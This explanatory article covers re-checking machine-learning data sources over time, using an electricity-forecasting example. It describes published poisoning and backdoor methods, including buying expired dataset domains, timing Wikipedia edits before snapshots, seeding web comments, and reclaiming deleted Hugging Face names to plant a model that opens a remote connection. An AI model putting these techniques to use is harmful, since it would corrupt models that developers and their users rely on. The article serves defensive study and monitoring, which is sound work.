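# Re-checking data sources over time in machine learning pipelines: the trust-but-verify principle

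## What trust-but-verify means for data sources

Trust-but-verify means using data from outside an organisation's control once the source has passed inspection, and continuing to test whether it would still pass. This matters in machine learning because a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than written instructions, so anyone who can change the examples can change the model. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) listed 78 security risks in a generic machine learning system and judged the data the most important part to secure, well ahead of the learning algorithm.

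Few developers of machine learning models produce all their own data. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, attributes much of the field's rapid progress to shared public datasets, pretrained models and software tools. It also considers trust in these resources a security weakness, because an attacker can undermine a dataset by quietly altering a small part of it. Data can also become unreliable without an attack. If a weather station gets a new thermometer or a supplier changes what a column means, a model that worked well with that source in spring can make poor predictions in autumn.

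### Following one delivery

Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand using hourly temperature readings it buys from a firm that runs weather stations. The firm is the *data source*, meaning the party, site, sensor or system that data comes from, as distinct from the data itself. The firm's continuing stream of hourly files is the *feed*. Tracing a single file shows where the company depends on the firm.

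The data are collected before the company sees them. The company can't inspect the collection from its offices, so it relies on the thermometer in the field to work, on the station to be where the firm says it is, and on the firm to pass on what the thermometer showed.

At ingestion, the company's server accepts the file, and the company trusts that the weather firm sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Timing is also a matter of trust because, as McGraw and colleagues point out, an attacker can easily control network delay. Ingestion is the sensible time to store a *snapshot*, a fixed copy of the source's data from a known time, because the firm may have corrected or replaced the readings by next week. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises adding a digital signature at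 this point, a cryptographic mark that lets anyone detect a later change to the dataset.

The engineers then clean the readings, convert them and join them to other data, relying on each column to keep the same meaning. If the weather firm switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit without notice, the file still arrives complete, on time and from the right sender, but the forecasts will be wrong. (NSA gives a similar example with miles and kilometres.) This step also adds a second source, electricity meters, which have their own problems. They supply the past demand figures that the model needs as labels, the right answers it must learn to predict.

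Training turns the readings into model parameters. The company then can't easily undo its reliance on them, because removing the influence of particular data usually means retraining from scratch, which McGraw and colleagues call expensive and often infeasible. Around this time, the company also records a *baseline* of the source's normal behaviour, such as its usual range and share of missing values, to compare with later deliveries.

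After deployment, the model turns each new file from the same feed into a forecast within minutes, so the company has almost no time to check the file before relying on it. The model's output may not reveal a problem either, because neural classifiers can stay confident on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson found this in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a review of 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial sensors and similar equipment.

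Some months later the company retrains the model and adds the accumulated live files to the training set, a step that is easy to overlook. Nobody examined these files closely when they were only inputs, but they now shape the next model and perhaps the next baseline. NSA and its partners therefore want new data and user feedback verified to the same standard as the original training data each time they enter a model. A model's own output can also end up in its training data. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google Translate, in its early days, trained on pages it had translated itself.

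*Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. For example, someone might slightly alter the temperature readings so that forecasts run low every winter evening. A *backdoor* is misbehaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as one odd sequence of readings, so ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss it. An attacker can plant one through the training data or by publishing a ready-made model for others to adopt. Some poisoning depends mainly on timing. In *split-view poisoning*, content changes after a dataset's curator has looked at it, while in *frontrunning poisoning*, someone briefly edits the content just before a snapshot.

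*Drift*, by contrast, is change in the statistical properties of data that nobody intended as an attack, such as the change in temperature readings as thermometers age and cities warm. The NSA treats the resulting loss of accuracy as natural and expected. Attacks are harder to detect as a result, because some movement away from the baseline will always happen.

*Lineage* is the record of where each piece of data came from, what anyone did to it and which models used it. Without lineage, a company that learns in June that a station began producing faulty readings in March cannot tell which of its models used those readings.

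### Data quality and data trustworthiness

Most checks that engineers already run measure data quality, meaning whether values are accurate, complete, timely and consistent. Data trustworthiness is different, though people often use the two terms loosely. Gopinath and colleagues offer a working definition of trustworthiness as the context- and time-dependent extent to which "verifiable evidence justifies relying on data for ...".

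Whether a data source is trustworthy depends on when the question is asked and what the data will be used for. Last March's stored readings never change, so neither does their accuracy. But if the company discovers that somebody had control of the station's computer throughout that month, it no longer has grounds for relying on those readings. The task matters because readings accurate to within two degrees may be good enough for a regional demand forecast but useless for deciding whether one particular pipe will freeze.

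The reviewers sorted the problems in their 27 studies into 16 concerns and divided these between two views. Source quality covers the origin, acquisition and handling of data, with five concerns:

- the identity and authenticity of the source
- traceability and lineage
- tampering and poisoning
- the way people combine and curate data
- the condition of the sensors

Content quality covers whether the values, labels, coverage and distributions still suit the task. It includes the other eleven, such as wrong or missing values, stale data, duplicates, outliers and drift. One fault can appear in both views. For example, a failing thermometer is a source problem, and the distorted readings it produces are a content problem. The reviewers devised this division themselves, and one of them did the selection and coding alone, so it is better to treat it as a handy way to sort evidence than as an empirical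 finding.

Each kind of check can catch faults that the other misses. A content check compares new data with a reference, usually the baseline. If the thermometer was already faulty when the company recorded the baseline, faulty readings look normal and pass the check. Gopinath and colleagues regard this as a recurring risk, though not a universal one, and no single study in their set followed it from end to end. They describe a simulation of hydraulic monitoring in which gradual sensor drift fed into repeated rounds of training. Recall, the share of true cases that a model identifies, fell from 91.1% to 78.3%.

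A source check can confirm where data came from without confirming that the data is correct. For example, a perfect record of origin proves that a reading of four degrees came from station 14 at nine o'clock, but it doesn't prove that the temperature there was four degrees. NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, the signed metadata that some publishers attach to media files, help establish authenticity but do not settle whether the content is true.

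### The principle

Trust-but-verify means that an approved data source may be used, but its approval expires unless someone renews it based on evidence that the source did not supply.

The "trust" half of the principle means that approving a data source permits its use. Once the electricity company has approved the weather firm for demand forecasting, the firm's hourly files enter the pipeline without a person releasing each one. The approval covers only that task, so a colleague who wants the same readings for frost warnings needs a separate approval.

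Expiry is stricter than periodic checks, such as the NSA's advice that curators of web datasets download their listed material again from time to time and confirm that nobody has modified it. If everyone forgets a periodic check, the source stays in use, whereas a missed check under expiry ends the approval and stops the data, so somebody notices. Renewing an approval requires *re-validation*, which means repeating the checks the source first passed and deciding whether to keep, limit or withdraw the approval.

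The demand for outside evidence is probably the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose the weather firm publishes a cryptographic hash with each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the firm computed the hash. But an intruder inside the firm could alter the readings before computing the hash, and it would still match. NSA recommends that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their own data is clean, and such a certificate has the same weakness. It may deter carelessness, and it gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but the buyer is still relying on the source's word. Better evidence would be readings from a neighbouring station under different ownership or from a thermometer on the company's own roof, or a hash that the company itself stored earlier. For web data, NSA suggests accepting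 a pairing of image and caption only when it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them.

"Trust but verify" entered arms control as a Russian maxim. Reagan (1987) quoted it to Mikhail Gorbachev in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and Gorbachev replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. Reagan next described the treaty's inspection teams. Each side's inspectors would live on the other's territory, so the evidence would not come only from the government under inspection.

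### One-time vetting and zero trust

A company can instead vet a source once, before first use, and rely on it from then on. This requires only one examination per source, and it may be nearly enough for a dataset that never changes and is held as a snapshot in the company's own storage. It is not quite enough because the company may later learn of an earlier problem, as with the intruder in March. One-time vetting works poorly for a feed, because deliveries continue for years and no scheduled check would reveal a change of owner or a break-in. The *exposure window*, the period in which the company accepts data from a compromised source, is therefore open-ended.

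Zero trust lies at the other extreme. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a set of security ideas under which no user or device is trusted merely because of where it is on a network or who owns it. The system authenticates and authorises both user and device before each session. In NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the criteria for granting access include the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the user's location and whether the user is behaving as usual, and the system continuously reassesses access afterwards.

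All of those criteria concern who is asking and with what equipment, not whether the data is accurate, such as whether it was four degrees at station 14. A weather firm with valid credentials and a healthy server can deliver poisoned readings through a zero trust gateway that works perfectly. Zero trust governs access, while trust-but-verify, as used here, governs reliance on content, so the two conflict less than their names suggest. NSA and its partners recommend both zero trust infrastructure and repeated data checks in the same document.

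The expense is considerable, though good figures are scarce. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on its zero trust practice guide. Network World's *Zero trust isn’t broken, but most companies are doing it wrong* (2026) cites an Accenture finding that 88% of organisations had significant challenges implementing zero trust, and a Gartner survey in which 35% of those that had attempted it, wholly or in part, suffered failures that hurt the organisation. These survey figures are second-hand and cover whole corporate networks, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of checking a data feed.

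Extending zero trust to content would mean independently confirming every reading before use. The company would have to own or buy a second measurement for every hour at every station. If the second measurement were good enough to judge the first, the company could use it instead, so full verification tends to make the original source redundant. Trust-but-verify costs less because it checks only a sample. The company pays for recurring checks, some independent reference data and the staff time to act on alarms, and it accepts that bad data may get in between checks.

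### The objection that it trusts too much

John Kindervag, who developed zero trust as an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the older slogan, "trust but verify", did harm. Forrester had found that most security professionals "trust a lot but verify very little", as he is quoted in the *CISO Best Practices Cheat Sheet* (2025) from ISC2, a professional body for security staff. He explained in eWeek's *Is Trust Dead in Enterprise Security?* that trusting is easy. Verifying takes work, so people tend to skip it. His alternative, according to Forrester's *TechnoPolitics Podcast*, was "verify then trust".

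His leading example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at Teledata Communications in 1999 and 2000, who sold credit reports to a Nigerian crime ring. By ISC2's account, he charged $60 a time and left behind a hidden mechanism that leaked data for two years after his departure. The case is an imperfect parallel because Cummings was an insider taking data out, not a supplier sending it in. But data feeds are prone to the same problem of access staying open long after the reason for it has gone.

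McGraw and colleagues bring a milder version of the objection into machine learning with their principle "Be Reluctant to Trust", which keeps trust between the parts of a system to a minimum. But they also answer most of it, noting that machine learning often depends on amounts of data that engineers cannot fully understand or vet, and that trusting certain properties of the data is sometimes more practical. NSA and its partners call the filtering of training data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe precise methods. If nobody can check all the content of a large feed, its users are relying on some of it unchecked, even if they call the arrangement zero trust.

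The reply seems right about content that no one could check, but it does not justify skipping checks that are feasible on every delivery, such as who sent the file and whether it changed on the way. Kindervag's complaint was about what people do, which a better definition does not fix by itself. Expiry helps because neglect now interrupts the supply of data, but it also creates pressure to renew approvals without looking, which adds paperwork to one-time vetting without adding any checks. NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to do the work not to use web-crawled datasets at all until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

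## How a reliable source becomes compromised

An approval records what a source was like on the day somebody examined it. The electricity company uses readings that arrive later, when the weather firm may have changed. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, someone may swap a file after a program confirms that it is safe but before the program opens it. The gap may last only a fraction of a second in software, but it can last for years with a data source.

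Maintainers of many large web image datasets publish only an index, a list of web addresses with captions, because distributing copies of the images would take too much storage or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user then downloads the images separately. The maintainer's judgement applies to the content that was at an address when they looked at it, but the model trains on the content that is there when the user downloads it, which is decided by whoever controls the address by then.

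Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, developed two attacks that exploit gaps of this kind. They examined whether an attacker could get bad data into a training set at all, which earlier researchers had mostly assumed when they studied the resulting damage. Split-view poisoning exploits the long gap between t and t′. Frontrunning poisoning targets datasets that a curator copies at regular intervals and exploits the few minutes between a bad edit and its removal. Both attacks assume that the attacker is an outsider with little money or skill and that the maintainers are honest throughout.

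### The domain or account passes to a new owner

Domain names are rented, and once the holder stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and answer requests still sent to the old address. Criminals had already done this with the lapsed domains of defunct banks. Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten image datasets. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, all failed to find it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar had it for sale, leaving out domains held by squatters.

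| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
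| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets had generally decayed further, though COYO-700M, from 2022, had a larger expired share than CC-3M, from 2018. The researchers tested COYO-700M on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, and found that about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains visited early had lapsed before its makers published the index, so even users who downloaded it within hours of its release were exposed.

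The attack is cheap because an attacker can start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M for $60 a year.

An attacker who controls old addresses can do harm only if people still download the datasets. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, answering every image request with "not found". They received about 15 million requests a month, though this rate is less certain than the total because the paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another. About 77% of the traffic carried the browser label built into img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, but some came from unrelated visitors and general web crawlers. To exclude these, the team counted a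 download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. More than 800 downloads met both conditions, and an attacker holding those domains could have poisoned all of them.

The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays in the index. Carlini and colleagues worked around this by choosing images whose captions already contained the word they wanted, such as "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of those images with one unrelated picture and trained a model on the result. They did this for ten words, and in 60% of cases the model gave the unrelated picture the false label. In a second test, they used captions labeled unsafe in the index, and an image safety filter then rejected about 90% of the harmless pictures they had chosen.

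They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. Among CC-3M domains hosting more than ten images, they found one, owned by a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they examined a few thousand domains and found none that looked malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack on those two datasets up to 2022, but it doesn't cover the other eight datasets or anything later. The NSA and its partners called both attacks viable threats in 2025, still based on the 2023 measurements rather than any incident.

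The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection, such as a hash for each image, is missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three more had come out without it since they first released their paper. This seems a fair answer, because the protection helps only if people use it.

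Since then, security researchers have found the same weakness in account names. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, identifies each model by its author's account name followed by the model's name, and many programs fetch models by that full name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Programs that refer to that name will then fetch the replacement.

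Whether users can notice the change depends on how the original author left. If the author deleted the account, requests for the model fail with a 404 error until someone takes the name, so users have a chance to notice. If the author first transferred the model to another organisation, perhaps after a merger, requests keep working because Hugging Face redirects them to the new location (code 307). Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the attacker's model replaces the original without any interruption. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects. They tested only models, but the attack probably works on Hugging Face datasets too, because they are also stored under account names.

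*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes a related problem with the small AI applications that people host on Hugging Face. The site creates each application's web address by joining the owner's name and the application's name with a hyphen. It adds random characters only if another application is currently using that address. After the original application disappears, a stranger can obtain the same address, and any website that embedded the old application will display the stranger's content from a trusted Hugging Face domain. Because the website's owner has changed nothing, they have no obvious reason to check it.

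### Someone breaks into the host or a maintainer's account

A break-in does not change who owns a domain or the name on an account, so checking these does not detect it. An intruder with a maintainer's password can also publish altered files through the usual channel. Carlini and colleagues excluded break-ins from their study, noting that they would only add to an attacker's success.

Public reports of someone using stolen credentials to alter a training dataset are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary web crime. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs many security scanners, between January and May 2026. At least five scanners had flagged each domain as malicious. Mashood and Nabeel classed 10.7% of the domains, about 162,000, as legitimate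 sites that attackers had compromised. Attackers had registered the rest themselves, typically about two months before detection.

Mashood and Nabeel arrived at the 10.7% figure with a rough rule that counted a domain as compromised if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular or if its registration was at least three years old. About 97% of the cases qualified on age alone. An old domain that a criminal bought from its owner would also count, so the figure mixes break-ins with changes of ownership. It is also not the chance that a particular site will be broken into, because every domain in the sample was already malicious. Still, it suggests that a long, clean history is a weak reason to exempt a source from re-checks.

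### Outside contributors alter it

Some sources accept contributions from almost anyone and depend on moderators to remove the bad ones. Wikipedia's editors, for example, often undo vandalism within minutes. However, people who train models on Wikipedia mostly use its published snapshots, because it forbids crawling the live site. A snapshot preserves each page as it was when the snapshot was taken, including any vandalism that an editor removed ten minutes later.

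Suppose editors need a time Δ to remove a bad edit, and the snapshot process reaches the article at time t. The edit gets into the snapshot if the attacker makes it between t − Δ and t, so the attacker has to predict t. Carlini and colleagues showed that this is fairly easy for English Wikipedia. The snapshots begin on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia, which runs the site, publishes the progress of each one live. Several programs then work through the articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed each time, and finish in just under a day. This gives a simple estimate:

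t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ and t₀,prev are the start times of the current and previous snapshots, and t_prev is when the previous snapshot reached the article. If the last snapshot reached an article nine hours after starting, the next one probably will too. Wikipedia does not publish t_prev, but the article's edit history shows that it falls between the last edit included in the previous snapshot and the first edit left out. Neighbouring articles narrow the range further. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time the researchers later reconstructed.

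They then measured how long reversals took over 18 months of edits, and about 32% took more than an hour. Combining the two results, they estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get a bad edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

The researchers reached that estimate without making any edits, which they thought would be unethical, and used editors' comments to infer how quickly edits are reversed. They chose the best timing with hindsight, and expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on internet addresses to keep any real attacker well below 6.5%. On the other hand, they used cautious estimates of the snapshot times and allowed only one attempt per article, while a determined attacker could keep restoring an edit to a few chosen pages. The NSA guidance repeats the figure without most of these qualifications. The figure is best read as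 a measure of how predictable the snapshots were in 2022. Of the 35 other language editions that the team could analyse, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions finish their snapshots sooner, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The effect on a model also depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*), so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the collection, or one document in 23,000. That could still be enough for some attacks, since earlier researchers planted a backdoor with about 250 documents.

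Graf and colleagues looked for a route that reaches more of the web, and they chose comment sections. An attacker could post the same claim under thousands of articles on sites that belong to other people, much as propagandists do with human readers. To estimate how much of it would end up in training data, they multiplied the chances of passing three stages:

- **The page has comments.** They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training collections.
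- **The comment survives conversion to plain text.** This happened in 71.9% of cases.
- **The page passes the usual filters for format, language and quality.** Only 5.5% did.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers analyzed web advertisements the same way, but that route failed because the text that crawlers extract never includes the advertisements' text.

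These figures come from a simulation in which the team replaced comments in stored pages and posted nothing online. The first stage probably overstates what an attacker could do, since a page with comments may still require an account or have a moderator who deletes spam. Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would outweigh all of Wikipedia, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share. In separate experiments, they trained small models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models picked up the preference, though later fine-tuning on clean conversations removed much of it, especially in the larger ones.

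### The owner serves crawlers something different

A website can send one page to a human visitor and another to a crawler, the program that AI companies use to collect text. Some owners now do this in protest against companies that take their work for training. No one else has taken control of the site, so a check of ownership or security would find nothing wrong.

The most openly hostile of these efforts is Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. Futurism reported that the project aims to get crawlers to collect training data that will damage AI models. It also repeated a claim by The Register's source that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) explains that a participating site forwards requests that appear to come from crawlers to the project's feed, which generates new text for every request.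 The text resembles technical documentation and source code but contains errors of meaning. The feed even returns generated text when a crawler requests robots.txt, the file that normally lists the pages crawlers should avoid.

Two older tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, produce decoy pages mainly to waste a crawler's time. Iocaine sits in front of an existing website and serves suspected crawlers pages that contain only strings of words and links to more such pages. Nepenthes generates meaningless sentences that imitate the word patterns of books or web pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sells a similar product called AI Labyrinth. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an English-language article, large publishers including AP and Condé Nast have begun using it.

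Poison Fountain is probably the greater danger to a training set, because its output looks worth keeping. Experiments by Graf and colleagues support this indirectly. They ran poisoned text through the automated rewriting that some developers apply to training data, and the rewriting removed unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary language.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much decoy text has reached a commercial model because, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* points out, the companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that filtering makes the big chatbots hard to poison, and that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are easier targets because they use narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article gives no measurements, but the reasoning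 is plausible. A thousand bad pages would be a tiny fraction of a collection of billions, but they could make up a large part of a specialist dataset, such as one on transformer maintenance.

An owner can also publish the same bad content to everybody. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make barely visible changes to their images that mislead a model. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article for his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That is too fast for retraining, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live web search. A system that searches the web as it answers can give users bad content less than a day after a source publishes it.

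### One of the source's own suppliers is compromised

The weather firm may buy some of its readings from a smaller operator that the electricity company has never heard of. If that operator fails, the electricity company receives bad readings from the weather firm, even though it has checked the firm and the firm has done nothing dishonest.

Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers run models from a catalogue that includes Hugging Face models. They searched each catalogue for models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts, and found several. On Vertex AI, some of these still carried a green check mark, meaning that Google had verified that they could be deployed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would open a connection back to their own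 computers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the isolated environment in which it ran. The same method worked on Azure.

The researchers did this as a demonstration and afterwards removed the hidden code from the Vertex AI model. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. Before these scans began, customers who trusted Google's check mark were also relying on an account on another company's site that anyone could have taken over.

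Datasets also inherit problems from the larger datasets they are drawn from. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest collections whole and more often use smaller subsets. LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, for example, consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Someone who vets either one by name may never learn that it depends on LAION-2B-en's expired domains. The NSA and its partners warn that a developer who builds on another party's model likewise inherits any problems in its training data.

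### An honest change upstream alters the meaning

Finally, a source can become compromised without an attacker when its supplier changes units (as in the Celsius example), replaces a sensor, or cleans up its categories. Every value may be correct under the supplier's new definition but wrong under the old one, which the customer still uses.

In one small documented case, a squatter took over a domain listed in CC-3M, apparently for advertising revenue and with no interest in machine learning. The index kept the original captions, so anyone who then downloaded the dataset received advertisements paired with descriptions of the photographs that used to be there.

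The meaning of data can also change while the data remains accurate. The NSA guidance describes a company merger after which employees begin opening files they never used before. The access logs are still accurate, but a security model trained on the old pattern may flag ordinary work as an intrusion.

Harmless changes to images on the web are very common because website owners often resize, compress and replace them. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again about five months after its release, some 175 million images no longer closely matched the originals. Over half of CC-3M's surviving images had changed in five years. An attacker's few thousand substitutions would be a tiny fraction of these changes.

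### What an outsider could observe

Few of these changes are announced, but most leave a trace that a customer could find without the source's help. The table lists the most likely signs of each change and its usual speed. The entries are partly inferred, because several of the routes have few documented cases.

| Route | What an outsider could observe | Sudden or gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Domain or account passes to a new owner | A recent purchase date in the domain's registration record; a period of failed lookups or 404 errors; a redirect to a different author | Sudden at each address, gradual across a large dataset as domains lapse one by one |
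| Break-in at the host or a maintainer's account | Often nothing in the ownership records; perhaps an unannounced change to old files, or security scanners flagging the site | Usually sudden, though a patient intruder can make small changes over months |
| Outside contributors | Edits just before a snapshot that editors soon reverse; near-identical comments on unrelated sites | Sudden for a timed edit, gradual for a comment campaign |
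| Owner serves crawlers different content | A page that differs between a crawler's request and an ordinary browser's; new text at every visit; endless links to more generated pages. Images altered for everyone show none of these signs | Sudden once the owner switches it on |
| Source's own supplier is compromised | Little, unless the source names its suppliers; sometimes a catalogue entry whose original author no longer exists | Sudden, but delayed until the source next collects from its supplier |
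| Honest upstream change | A notice or a revised data description; a jump in values that matches a change of units; captions that no longer fit their images | Sudden for a change of units or categories, gradual for ageing sensors or changing habits |

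## Listing the sources and deciding how often to re-check them

People will notice most of these signs only if they know where to look. For example, someone at the electricity company can notice and report that the weather firm's domain has changed hands only if they know which domain it is, who owned it when the source was approved, and whom to tell. A source register records these facts, with one entry for each data source.

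Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Participants described teams that each looked after one source, model or check, while no one looked after the chain connecting them. A defect could then pass through several stages that each looked correct. One engineer said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles and other safety-critical AI, so the interviews show that this gap in responsibility exists but not how common it is elsewhere.

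### What the register holds

The electricity company's entry for the weather firm might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The firm's legal name, its parent company, its domain and the domain's expiry date | Shows when control has passed to someone else |
| Means of access | Server address, certificate, the account that downloads the files | Tells engineers what to cut off in an emergency |
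| Who can write to it | The firm's data team and its field technicians | Shows how many people or passwords could let bad data in |
| Its own suppliers | A smaller operator that runs 300 of the 2,000 stations | Extends the watch to companies with no direct contract |
| Approval | 3 March, for demand forecasting only, with the inspection report and a comparison against the company's own thermometer | Lets a reviewer repeat the same checks |
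| Baseline | Usual range, share of missing values, and a hash of the snapshot behind these figures | Gives later deliveries something to match |
| Models that use it | Every version of the demand forecast | Shows what a bad delivery could damage |
| Person responsible | A named engineer and a deputy | Gives alarms and expiry notices somewhere to go |

People often enter the owner's name in the "who can write" field, which can be badly wrong. Almost anybody can edit Wikipedia, for example. The field also matters for data that stays inside an organisation. One architect in the interviews described a coding agent, an AI program that writes software with some independence, whose stored memory had become corrupted. It responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, and they reported that no role in their organisations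 owned it. Agent memory is a data source and needs its own entry in the list.

A spreadsheet is enough for a dozen sources. For larger collections, RAND's *Data Provenance* lists several ready-made tools. One is CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials, a standard format for listing what went into a model. This format would probably need extra fields for review dates and the person responsible.

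The register needs protection because an intruder who can rewrite the baseline can make bad deliveries look normal. NSA and its partners recommend recording changes to data in a signed, append-only ledger (one that people can add to but not edit), and the same design suits the register. In *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, AWS tells customers to record who changed training data, what they changed and when.

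### Ranking the sources

A company with 200 sources can't examine them all every month, so it can rank them by how much harm a bad delivery could do and how easily each source could change unnoticed.

The register's list of models is a good starting point for judging how much harm a bad source could do. The harm also depends on how much of a model's data comes from the source, how soon the model uses each delivery, and whether anyone can reverse the resulting decision. Within minutes of arriving, a bad temperature file could lead the electricity company to buy too little power for a cold evening. A mistake in a calendar of public holidays would spoil one day's forecast, and someone would probably spot it.

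A source is more likely to change unnoticed if many people can write to it, it publishes no hashes, or the company has no independent measurement to compare it with. Constant harmless changes also make a harmful one harder to notice.

The ranking should multiply the two judgements rather than add them. Suppose the company also uses a volunteer website that lists concerts and football matches. Almost anyone could alter its listings, but the listings affect the forecast only slightly, so the website belongs below the weather feed.

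### Calendar reviews and event triggers

NSA and its partners let the interval between checks depend on the system and its application. In government computer security, *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) covers how agencies can keep re-approving systems already in use. A review can be triggered by a date (time-driven) or by an event (event-driven).

PyPI, the main public library of Python software, uses domain expiry as an event trigger. Someone who buys the expired domain behind a developer's email address can request a password reset and take over the account, and this has happened to at least one PyPI project, in 2022. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) lists the usual stages of expiry: up to 45 days in which the owner can renew at the normal price, 30 days in which renewal costs more, and a final five days before the domain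 is released. When a domain enters the 30-day stage, PyPI stops treating its email addresses as verified and sends no password resets to them. By August 2025, about ten weeks after it started, PyPI had done this to more than 1,800 addresses.

Checks have to be frequent enough to catch the warning while it lasts. On the shortest version of that timetable, 35 days pass between expiry and release, so a monthly check will find the warning before a stranger can buy the domain, but a quarterly check may miss it. PyPI chose a 30-day interval for this reason, though it also describes daily checks for status changes.

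The electricity company could watch for these events:

| Trigger | What to look for | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | A new owner or registrar, or a creation date later than the approval | The firm moved to a cheaper registrar |
| Certificate | A different issuer or organisation name | Routine renewal, which also changes the expiry date |
| Maintainer | A new account or a new person with publishing rights | Staff turnover |
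| Licence | New restrictions, or a licence that has disappeared | A lawyer tidied the wording |
| Schema | New columns, units, data types or categories | An improvement at the source |
| Terms | New rules on use, or a new company name in the contract | Annual revision |
| Reported breach | News reports, security notices, warnings from scanners | The breach affected an unrelated part of the firm |
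| Statistical alarm | A departure from the baseline in the company's own monitoring | A heatwave |

A change to a data source's licence or terms can be the first public sign of a takeover. Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring* quotes NIST's own list of triggers, which also includes events on the customer's side, such as a new purpose for the system or a change in the official who authorises it. For a data source, that means a review when another team wants to use the data, and when the responsible engineer leaves.

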